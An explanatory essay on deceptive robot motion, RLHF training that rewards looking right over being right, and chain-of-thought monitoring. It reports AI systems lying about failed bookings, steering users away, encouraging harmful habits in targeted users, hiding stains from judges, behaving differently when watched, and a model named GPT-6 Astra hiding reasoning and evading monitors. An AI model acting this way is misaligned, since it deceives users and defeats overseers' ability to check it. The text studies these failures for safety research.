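*Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) argues that nobody can list in advance every feature a person might care about, so the robot's list will usually lack some. Even a feature on the list may not mean what the owner thinks, as the two interpretations of distance to the laptop showed. The teachers in the message game knew that they couldn't see the colors, but an owner who hears a familiar word may have no reason to suspect that the robot means something else by it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could show the intended behavior as well as name the feature.

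Someone who only watches another person act can also misjudge what that person wants if the two have different concepts. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard she could reach through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude she prefers fast food.

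The researchers turned this into a maze with two goals and some easily overlooked shortcuts. They simulated a walker who didn't know about the shortcuts and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. A standard IRL program confidently inferred the wrong preference. A program that also accounted for what the walker might not know inferred the right one, and the judgments of 100 people were closer to the second program's. However, the experimenters explicitly asked these people whether the walker knew about the shortcuts, which helped them.

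The owner of the coffee robot faces the same problem when the arm passes over her laptop. If the robot's objective includes a laptop feature but gives it too little weight, more demonstrations could correct the weight. If the objective has no such feature, the robot will learn nothing about laptops from more demonstrations, however clear they are. The motion looks the same in both cases, and the robot can report the problem only if its objective includes the feature.

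## Robot motion planned to mislead an observer

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, planned reaching motions that would mislead observers, whereas the designers of all the robots described so far wanted people to draw correct conclusions. A longer version, *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), reports seven studies and defines deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into believing that the robot is not moving toward its actual goal.

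### One observer model, several targets

The software uses the same observer model as for legible reaching, with the same probability for each goal. Only the quantity the software optimizes is different.

| Type of motion | What the software does over the whole movement |
|---|---|
| Legible | Raises the probability of the real goal |
| Exaggerating | Raises the probability of a decoy, which is a wrong goal |
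| Ambiguous | Keeps the probabilities of the real goal and the other goal as close as possible |
| Switching | Raises the probability of one goal, then the other, in turn |

In the earlier example, the legible path to object B, on the right, swung out to (2.5, 2.5), where the probability of B was 0.86. A path can instead use object A, on the left, as a decoy by swinging out to (−2.5, 2.5), where the probability of B is 0.14, and then cutting across to B. An ambiguous path runs up the middle, and the probability stays at 0.5 until the hand turns.

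The decoy path is 23 percent longer than the straight one because the hand has to come back from the wrong side. The legible path is 6 percent longer than the straight one. Dragan and colleagues remark that when there are two possible goals, the easier it is to make the real one clear, the more energy it takes to mislead an observer.

### How people mislead with motion

The researchers based these strategies on deceptive paths that six people and a professional animator drew for a disc on a screen in 11 scenes. In 67 percent of cases, the six people exaggerated the disc's motion toward a wrong goal, and in another 7 percent they sent it there directly before turning to the real one. They switched between goals in 14 percent of cases and kept the path ambiguous in about 5 percent. Often they had the disc circle the wrong goal first. The animator lined the disc up with the wrong goal, moved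 it almost all the way there, and turned at the last moment.

Six other people reached for real objects with their own arms, and three of them used the same exaggeration. One reached for the wrong object in an ordinary way and explained that in a game, an exaggerated reach would make an opponent suspicious.

### How often the motion fooled people

The researchers showed 234 people videos that stopped at one of three moments and asked them which goal the disc was heading for. The software's path, the animator's path and a typical participant's path all misled significantly more people than a straight path did. The software did about as well as the animator, although the test for equivalence was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The software's path revealed the goal fairly early, and 65 percent of viewers named the right one at the last of the three moments. The participant's hovering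 path misled people for longer.

In a comparison with 313 people, exaggeration misled viewers most, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching one. On the ambiguous path, the disc moved straight up the middle. Many viewers were unsure where it was heading, as the researchers intended, but a surprisingly large number were very confident that it was heading for one particular goal.

The method also worked with the arm of HERB, the robot from the reaching videos, in a test with 120 people. Some viewers reasoned that the arm's first movement would have been an inefficient way to reach the other bottle. This reasoning follows the principle of rational action, which usually helps people recognize a goal but here led them to the wrong one. When the arm turned toward its real goal, some viewers interpreted the turn to fit their first guess. One thought the arm was adjusting its angle to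 grasp the bottle they had guessed.

### Trust after the trick

Twelve people then played a game against HERB in which they had to guess which of two bottles it would grab and take that bottle first. HERB reached directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, people rated it significantly less trustworthy and a significantly better opponent. Several said it had kept to the rules, but they trusted it less knowing it could trick them. The paper's discussion section also lists intelligence among the ratings that rose significantly, but the reported change was not significant (p = 0.11). The study had no comparison group for which HERB reached directly in the third round too, so practice and losing the bottle may account for part of the change.

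Only seven of the twelve thought the deception was intentional. Two others believed a programmer had scripted the motion, and three attributed it to the mechanics of the arm, one of them saying that the robot "had to stretch its arm out". So people could lose a bottle to a misleading reach and still think the arm simply had to move that way.

Always signaling the wrong one of two goals stops working when the interaction is repeated, because the person can just choose the other. Dragan and colleagues treated this as a game in which the robot gains a point when the person guesses wrong and loses one when the person guesses right. The robot's best policy is to signal either the real goal or the wrong one at random, with equal probability.

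The researchers tried this with 51 people over six rounds. In each round, they stopped the disc halfway, asked people to guess its goal, and then showed where it went. In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone and the ambiguous path fooled about 40 percent. By the sixth, exaggeration had become significantly less effective than ambiguity. The mixed policy signaled the wrong goal in four rounds and the real one in two. It caused the most wrong guesses overall, because the true signals led people to keep believing the false ones.

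Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, found in simulation that fixed deceptive paths stopped working against a neural network that learned from each completed trip, but software that kept revising its paths could still mislead the network.

### Clear to one observer and unclear to another

Some robots have good reason to hide a goal from one person and show it to another. A soccer player does this when she feints to confuse an opponent while signaling to a teammate, an example from Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*. They also describe a truck that has to deliver two packages out of four, two of which are at factory A and two at factory B. A friendly observer can tell which factory each loaded package came from, but an adversary can't. If the truck takes one from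 each factory, the friend still has four possible pairs to consider. If it takes both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which two they are, while the adversary still has to consider all six pairs. The planner looks for the plan with the highest score:

score = (goals the adversary still considers − goals the friend still considers) ÷ (number of goals − 1)

The first plan scores (6 − 4) / 5 = 0.4 and the second scores (6 − 1) / 5 = 1. The method depends on the two observers seeing different things and the planner knowing what each can see.

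Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, apply the idea to continuous motion. Each observer sees only part of the area and has a "motive" between −1 and 1, which the planner takes as given. The score to maximize adds up, over all observers:

- motive × legibility, if the motive is positive or zero
- size of the motive × (1 − legibility), if it is negative

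Legibility is scored as usual, but only from the part of the path that the observer can see. Against an unfriendly observer, the software can plan a path that favors a decoy or one that stays out of view. In one scene, a straight path scored 0.438 for both a friendly and an unfriendly observer. A path that stayed out of the unfriendly observer's view scored 0.540 for the friendly observer and 0 for the unfriendly one. A decoy path scored 0.539 for the friendly observer and 0.294 for the unfriendly one.

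When the two observers' views overlap completely, misleading the unfriendly observer lowers the friendly one's score. In one scene, a friendly observer with a motive of 1 stood inside the view of a mildly unfriendly one, and the friendly observer's score fell from 0.431 on the straight path to 0.390. Yammanuru and colleagues tested only computed observers, so nobody knows yet whether people would draw the intended conclusions. The optimizer's paths also became more extreme the longer it ran, much as the early reaching software's did without its trust region.

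These planners have legitimate uses. Cao and colleagues give the example of trucks that carry cash through a city and shouldn't reveal where they are going. Yammanuru and colleagues mention games and military operations. They also describe earlier software that routes a robot away from crowds and private offices when its errand is sensitive. The detour also protects people in those offices from being recorded.

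### What a legible movement is evidence of

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) treats making a goal clear and hiding it as opposite cases of one planning problem. Both depend on controlling what an observer infers, so anyone who builds a robot that can make its goal clear has also built most of what it needs to hide that goal.

The possibility of a false signal limits how confident an observer should be about a robot's goal. Suppose she knows that the robot's software always signals one of two goals, A or B, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it signals the real one. If she had no reason to favor either goal beforehand and the robot's hand swings toward B, Bayes' rule gives B a probability of 0.9. A wider swing can't raise this probability, because it only makes it clearer which goal the software is signaling. If she thinks true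 and false signals are equally likely, the probability is 0.5 and she learns nothing about the real goal from the motion.

She therefore needs other grounds for confidence, such as an inspection of the software, a record of the robot's past trips, or the knowledge that the manufacturer would gain nothing by misleading her. A robot whose software ignores observers doesn't raise this problem. Its straight reach may be harder to interpret, but it results from going after the object, and nobody designed it to affect her beliefs. Legible motion is easier to interpret, but it is chosen partly for its effect on her beliefs.

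If a manufacturer using the mixed-observer planner gave a robot's owner a motive value of −0.25, she would see paths that were slightly less clear than they could be. She could not tell from the paths that her value was negative.

### Whether the truth comes out

A reaching hand soon arrives at its real goal, so a false signal about that goal lasts only a few seconds. The agents in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) steer toward a moving false goal, or stay between it and the real one, but all of them eventually turn to the real goal. The observer can then compare the signal with the outcome, and a robot that often misleads her will lose her trust. This argument is strong for reaching, and the falling success of repeated exaggeration supports it. But it also requires people to interpret the outcome correctly, and five of the twelve bottle-game players did not think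 they had been deliberately tricked.

An objective has no such endpoint. The hasty coffee robot finishes every trip at the right coaster and differs from the careful one only when a laptop is in the way. If that happens on one trip in a thousand and the robot makes three trips a day, evidence of the difference appears about once every eleven months, and that evidence may be a ruined laptop.

A robot can also mislead someone about its objective while giving up little reward. The hasty robot could pass for careful by taking the long route past a laptop only when the owner was watching, losing one point of reward each time. A planner that models what each observer can see already has the information needed to do this. In the mixed-observer scene, the robot best hid its goal from an unfriendly observer by staying out of view. An objective is easier to hide this way because it so rarely affects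 the robot's behavior.

An owner also lacks feedback about the robot's real objective, whereas people in the six-round experiment, like the neural network in the simulation, learned the real goal after every round. She could record every trip, including those she didn't watch, and look for laptops in the recordings. This would expose a robot that behaves differently when unobserved, but only if she already suspected that laptops mattered. Dragan and colleagues suggest that robots could convey or deceive about more than goals, including "higher level behaviors", but they did not test this.

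### Should robots ever deceive?

Some roboticists think robots should be able to deceive. In *Acting deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) used game theory to develop an algorithm that determines whether a social situation warrants deception. Dragan and colleagues cite physical therapy research in which a misleading display led patients to exert more force, which may help them recover. They add that a robot able to calculate how misleading a movement is could also avoid misleading people by accident, as HERB seemed to mislead them in the tea-order study.

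Robots can also mislead people in milder ways, as entertainment. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm offered people a toy cone and pulled it away several times, as some ice cream vendors do. Ninety people tried both this and a plain handover. They found the teasing version more enjoyable and engaging, and the robot slightly more competent. But they rated the robot as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and felt less safe. Whether they got the cone made no significant difference to how safe they felt. Kim and colleagues conclude that such tricks could suit entertainment, hospitality or shops, but probably not healthcare, transport or industrial work.

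Opponents also object to deceptive robots for reasons other than the loss of trust. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers robots problematic if their processes or appearance involve deception, threaten human dignity or violate Kant's requirement of respect for humanity. On this view, a patient who is tricked by a display into working harder has grounds to object even if she recovers faster, because nobody let her decide. The same work acknowledges that people sometimes pay to be deceived, which suggests that consent matters a great deal.

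The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. A robot can give false information about the outside world, which he considers ethically the same as a human lie. It can also seem to have an ability it lacks, such as affection, or conceal one that it has. Danaher regards concealment as a form of betrayal, and *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) adds that a robot that hides its real dangers denies people the information they need to consent to dealing with it.

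Much of the disagreement is about what the deceived person is entitled to know. A robber has no right to know the cash truck's destination, and a player who joins a guessing game has agreed to some trickery. But an owner deciding whether to keep using a robot or correct it needs to know its objective. Hiding that from her comes closest to the concealment Danaher condemns, and none of the arguments for deception in therapy, games or defense justify it. Rules about when a designer may choose a misleading target also don't cover systems that learn during training to mislead people without anyone having chosen it.

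## Systems trained on what human judges believe they see

A system can learn to mislead people even if nobody has given it a decoy to aim for. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes simulated robots that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained on people's judgments of short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp objects, but instead it put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

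### How training produced the false grasp

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the training method, which belongs to a family called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks that people can recognize but can't easily write a formula for, such as a backflip. Three processes run side by side:

1. The robot acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more reward from a second program, the reward predictor.
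2. The software picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair.
3. The software adjusts the reward predictor to fit all the choices the person has made so far.

The reward predictor uses a version of the noisy-rational model:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(reward of clip 1) ÷ (exp(reward of clip 1) + exp(reward of clip 2))

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

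Suppose the simulated hand, moving at random, stops between the camera and the object. On a flat screen, this looks much like a grasp, and the person prefers it to a clip of the hand waving in empty space. If she prefers it nine times out of ten, the formula gives the blocked view a reward about 2.2 higher, and the learning algorithm makes the hand block the view more often. A real grasp would look no better to her, and it is presumably harder to find by trial and error because the fingers have to close in the right place.

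More comparisons of the same kind would not have corrected the false grasp, because a person who saw it again would probably approve of it again. They do correct some errors that people can see. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. A person who sees that rally can mark it down.

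OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The training method could stay the same, because the judges could now tell a hand around the object from one in front of it.

### Goodhart's law and three failures

The false grasp is another example of Goodhart's law. Looking like a grasp is good evidence of a grasp only as long as the robot isn't being optimized to look that way. Training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score, so it may eventually produce behavior that looks right but isn't.

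When the target is what people believe or approve of, this can happen in at least three ways.

| Failure | Why the score rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The observer model is wrong | The behavior suits the modeled person, while real people understand less | A reaching arm takes a huge detour that the model rates as very clear |
| The appearance replaces the result | The judge believes that the system has done something it hasn't | A hand blocks the camera's view of an object |
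| The system changes the person | The person's beliefs about the world or her wishes shift to suit the system | A booking assistant talks a customer out of a trip it failed to book |

One system can fail in several of these ways, and a remedy for one failure may do nothing about another.

### When the model of the judge is wrong

The reaching arms used an observer model that researchers had written by hand. In RLHF, the reward predictor plays a similar role, and its accuracy is limited by the human choices it learned from. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between unfamiliar texts, and people failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. In another test, software generated several responses and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. When half the preferences in the training data were corrupted, the chosen responses were no better than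 random ones, but their predicted rewards kept rising, so a developer who watched only those rewards would have missed the problem.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer such questions without having a real preference. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. This shows how much the training target can depend on who is answering, though it doesn't prove that the new verdicts were right.

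One remedy is to limit how far a system may depart from expected behavior, as the trust region did for robot arms reaching for objects. The equivalent for a language model is a penalty for drifting from its original responses. Such limits help if the model of the judge fails only on unusual behavior. They can't correct preferences that were wrong from the start, and they would do little to prevent the false grasp, because a hand in front of an object is in an ordinary position.

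### What happened and what the judge believes happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of RLHF for judges who see only part of what a system does. It distinguishes two quantities:

- the true return, which is the total reward for what really happened, by the judge's own standards
- the believed return, which is the average of the true returns of everything she thinks might have happened, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is

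The difference between a judge's believed return and the true return is her overestimation if the believed return is higher, and her underestimation if it is lower. RLHF favors the policy with the highest average believed return.

Suppose an owner comes home and judges two jobs her cleaning robot has done. The first job was to clean a stain on the carpet. Some stains come out completely, which is worth 10 points to her, but this one leaves a faint mark however long the robot scrubs, and that result is worth 7. The robot could also pull a rug over the stain, which is worth nothing. If she sees no mark, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the stain is gone and a 20 percent chance that it is under the rug, so her believed return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

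The other job is to clean the floor behind the sofa, which is worth 10. If the robot then puts the sofa back, she can't see the floor and thinks there is only a 50 percent chance the robot cleaned it, so her believed return is 5. If the robot leaves the sofa in the middle of the room, she can see that the floor is clean but has to push the sofa back herself, so the job is worth only 7.

| Job and policy | True return | Believed return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
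|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain: scrub it | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Stain: cover it with the rug | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Floor: clean it and put the sofa back | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Floor: clean it and leave the sofa out | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Training on her judgments favors the rug, because 8 is more than 7. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the system increases both the judge's overestimation and her believed return compared with the best policy. Training also favors leaving the sofa out. This is overjustification, in which the system reduces the judge's underestimation but lowers the true return. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail. The advisor is better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

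If the owner were suspicious enough to think there was more than a 30 percent chance that a missing mark was under the rug, scrubbing would look better to her. More trust would partly help with the sofa. If she were more than 70 percent sure that the robot had cleaned the hidden floor, the robot would no longer gain anything by leaving the sofa out. But training would still give it no reason to clean behind the sofa, because she can't tell whether it did.

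### Why one of the two must occur

Lang and colleagues proved that these two problems cover every case of a certain kind. Suppose that the policy training favors is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy is not one that training favors. Then the favored policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with the best one. The argument starts from an identity:

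believed return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

The favored policy has a higher average believed return than the best policy but a lower average true return. Its overestimation minus its underestimation must therefore be higher, so it has more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with a higher believed return is called deceptive inflation. Less underestimation together with a lower true return is called overjustification.

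The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge, that she follows the noisy-rational model based on believed returns, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy they favor. It also assumes that she doesn't know which policy produced the behavior. If she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, she would know how often the robot uses the rug, and her average believed return would equal the true one. Lang and colleagues consider such a judge unrealistic, but the case is a good argument for legible policies, because the better an owner understands what her robot tends to do, the less she has to rely on how the room looks.

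Another remedy is to build the judge's limited view into the training software. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simple simulations of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages or print overly long logs. Ordinary training never produced the best policy. Training that accounted for what the simulated person could see and believe produced it in three of the four, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the case that failed, the person saw the same log after a successful installation whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so her choices couldn't show how much she minded the suppression.

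The approach also requires knowing what a person believes after each observation. The researchers could specify these beliefs for a simulated person. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the mathematics of such belief models further. As alternatives, Lang and colleagues suggest paying for some judgments based on a full view, or letting the judge question the system about what she can't see. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that the system's answers are true.

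### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge the output of language models before and after this kind of training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators were given the story and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to check a model's program and could run their own tests on it.

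During training, a cheaper automatic score stood in for the evaluators. The table shows the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Automatic score based on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | Human judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about stories | General preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
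| Programming | The two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, which were harder to read and could pass an evaluator's own tests despite being wrong. On the stories, the trained models invented more convincing evidence.

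These results are weaker evidence than they first seemed that standard training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software had cut the stories very short during training. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the answers was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check whether it was true.

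The critics then repeated the training with general preferences, using full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the score no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but that misleading pattern did not return. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from using full stories, but the newer model or the other changes must be at least part of the reason the pattern disappeared.

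Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did approve more wrong answers, so the study is still evidence that a system can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens when the scorer can see what it is supposed to judge. The critics don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

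### Users whose approval can be won

Users usually reveal more about themselves to a model than paid evaluators do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval and disapproval from simulated users. One model acted as a booking assistant whose booking tool always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly if the assistant mentioned it.

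The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when it had not. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking a user who wanted to visit New York whether she was sure, given the weather. If this persuades her not to go, the assistant doesn't need to make a false claim about the booking.

In another experiment, a model played a therapist. When only 2 percent of the simulated users would reward it for encouraging harmful habits, it learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Someone who checked a random sample of conversations would have seen little wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often failed to show that the trained models had become more harmful.

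The researchers tried to correct the behavior by mixing in ordinary safety data, but this did little, even at up to 75 percent of the total. They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead more often steered users away from booking, which the second model was less likely to catch.

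All the users in this study were language models, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward bad advice. The study therefore shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people would give it.

### Asking for the rating later

A customer who rates a shopping assistant right after a conversation has to guess how her purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed simulating the outcome first and asking for the rating afterwards. A language model predicts what would happen if the customer bought the item, using the facts about the item and leaving out what the assistant told her, so the assistant can't make the prediction more favorable by being more persuasive.

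The researchers trained one assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Language models supplied both sets of ratings. Two hundred people then each used one of the assistants to look for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The product list didn't show features, so people had to ask the assistant about the one they needed. They could also ask about the price.

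| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returned purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A shop that collected only immediate ratings would have found the two assistants about equally good.

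The researchers also examined whether the first kind of training had confused the assistant or made it less honest. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports how often one of their models claimed that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. Training raised this rate from 11.8 to 67.9 percent when the model had been told that the product lacked the feature, and from 20.9 to 84.5 percent when it had no information about the feature. The researchers used separate multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model itself considered true. They found that it had mostly kept track of the facts, but its claims had become less dependent on them. The models came from the earlier shopping study, so this is a closer look at the same effect and not an independent confirmation.

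Training on feedback doesn't always make models more misleading. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared instruction-tuned models with their original versions. In conversations about housing, where deception helped with the task, the two tuned models were 32 and 235 percent more deceptive. In cooperative conversations, tuning reduced deception by up to 70 percent when the topic was nutrition and up to 24 percent when it was charity. The comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because tuning usually involves other training too, but it fits the idea that models learn to mislead people when doing so helps with the task.

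Later ratings only help if the problem has become visible by then. A buyer can easily check a television's resolution once it is out of the box, and the owner of the cleaning robot will find the stain when she moves the rug. But the hasty coffee robot's ordinary trips all end well, so later ratings would not expose its objective. A simulation could help, but only if someone thought to include a laptop on the table. Liang and colleagues say that tasks with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

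A later rating can also mislead if the system has changed what the person wants. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers designed the experiment so that users who tried it enjoyed it at first and therefore rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to play down the risks and encourage users to try it. The researchers acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic, but it shows that even a rating given after someone has acted on the advice can come too early to reflect the harm.

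### Keeping a check out of training

The remaining remedy is to train a system on something other than what people see, and use what they see only to check it. The owner of the cleaning robot could reward it for the weight of the dirt in its container and occasionally inspect the room. Training would then not reward the robot for making the room merely look clean, so her inspections would stay informative. She would still need them, because the robot could raise its score by emptying its container onto the floor and collecting the same dirt again.

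Wen and colleagues have some evidence for this approach. They also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct, without using the automatic stand-in for human judgment. These models answered more accurately, and when they were wrong, they misled the evaluators far less often. But this option is not always available, because developers often have no direct measure of correctness, which is why they use human judgment.

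A check also has to stay out of training to remain useful. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into the training of their therapist chatbot, it scored better on the standard tests but still encouraged harmful habits. The tests had become less informative, though a developer would have found the better scores reassuring. Something similar could happen more slowly if a developer keeps discarding versions that fail an inspection until one passes, because that version may only be better at passing.

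A channel can be inaccurate even if training never scored it. Williams and colleagues let their trained models write out their reasoning before answering, which the models had not done during training. In that reasoning, the models nearly always justified their harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

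## Language models and robots that write out their reasoning

The therapist chatbot excused its harmful advice in its chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. This text may be the closest thing a large learned system has to a readable objective. The coffee robots had three weights each, which fit in a small table, but a language model's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, none of which stands for anything as definite as the distance to a laptop.

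A chain of thought covers one decision at a time, so people still have to infer the model's general goals from many cases, as they do with demonstrations. But the text can refer to things that no engineer listed as features.

### Why the text can reveal intent

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehavior. They work at competing AI companies, research institutes and universities, and include Anca Dragan, who helped develop the legibility score for reaching robot arms.

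The argument for monitoring a model's reasoning starts with how developers train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they act or answer. In its pure form, this training rewards only the final answer, regardless of the text that led to it. A model may therefore learn to keep bad intentions out of its answers but not out of its reasoning. A second program, called a monitor, can read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so that people or software can block the action or investigate.

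Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's intentions to appear in its written reasoning. The first is that a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the Transformer, which processes each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack and can return to the lower layers only when the model writes a token and then reads it as input.

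The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they could do the task without it. This is less dependable because further training could change the habit, but both have been useful in practice. Models that exploit a flaw in their reward or sabotage a task have often written phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" beforehand. The text can also reveal a bad goal before the model has done anything wrong, whereas watching the hasty coffee robot on an empty table could not reveal its goal.

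Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may be incomplete. The model could write only the harmless part and do the rest inside its layers, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

An objective that ignores something is even harder to catch this way. The hasty robot might truthfully write that it is taking the straight path because that is the shortest. As with critical states, its owner would have to notice what was missing, which here is any mention of the laptop.

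### Measuring what a monitor can tell

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is difficult to test directly, so many researchers instead measure monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of two models that intend to cheat, only one of which writes this down and is therefore more monitorable.

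*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two inexpensive measures that any capable language model can apply to a model's written reasoning. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text. Coverage here means whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A text could score well on both and still give an argument that played no part in the model's decision.

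OpenAI's tests can detect some cases of this, because the researchers control what the model sees. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which introduced them, reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the three kinds of test:

- The researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether this influenced the answer.
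- The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to say which steps it took.
- The model does a task whose outcome can be checked, and the monitor has to predict a property of it, such as whether a coding agent cheated to raise its score.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears no innocent ones.

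### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists this among the most important facts about the launch.

Most of the decline in the tests came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they left out evidence the monitor needed. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

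But it remained in two sets of tests, one with health questions and one with destructive actions. The researchers' change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the change. A reader would have found that reasoning clear and been misled about why the model answered as it did. In a coding test, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described similar workarounds as ordinary reorganization of the code. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate.

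Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. On the health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the researchers' change more often, so someone who read only its reasoning would have missed what the answer disclosed. But monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

The researchers also measured how well models can control their chain of thought by telling them, for example, to write it only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. One instruction told Astra to think about anything except the question, which asked which official had a certain nickname. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Recalling a nickname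 takes little reasoning, so this fits the view that a model can hide only the reasoning it doesn't need to write down.

OpenAI then told Astra to carry out forbidden side tasks without alerting the monitors. Astra was more successful at this than Sol, particularly when the monitor saw only its reasoning. A monitor that saw the full record, and was designed to miss as little as possible, caught nearly every attempt. The researchers found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. However, Astra sometimes tried to evade monitoring merely because it was aware of being monitored, which Sol did not do.

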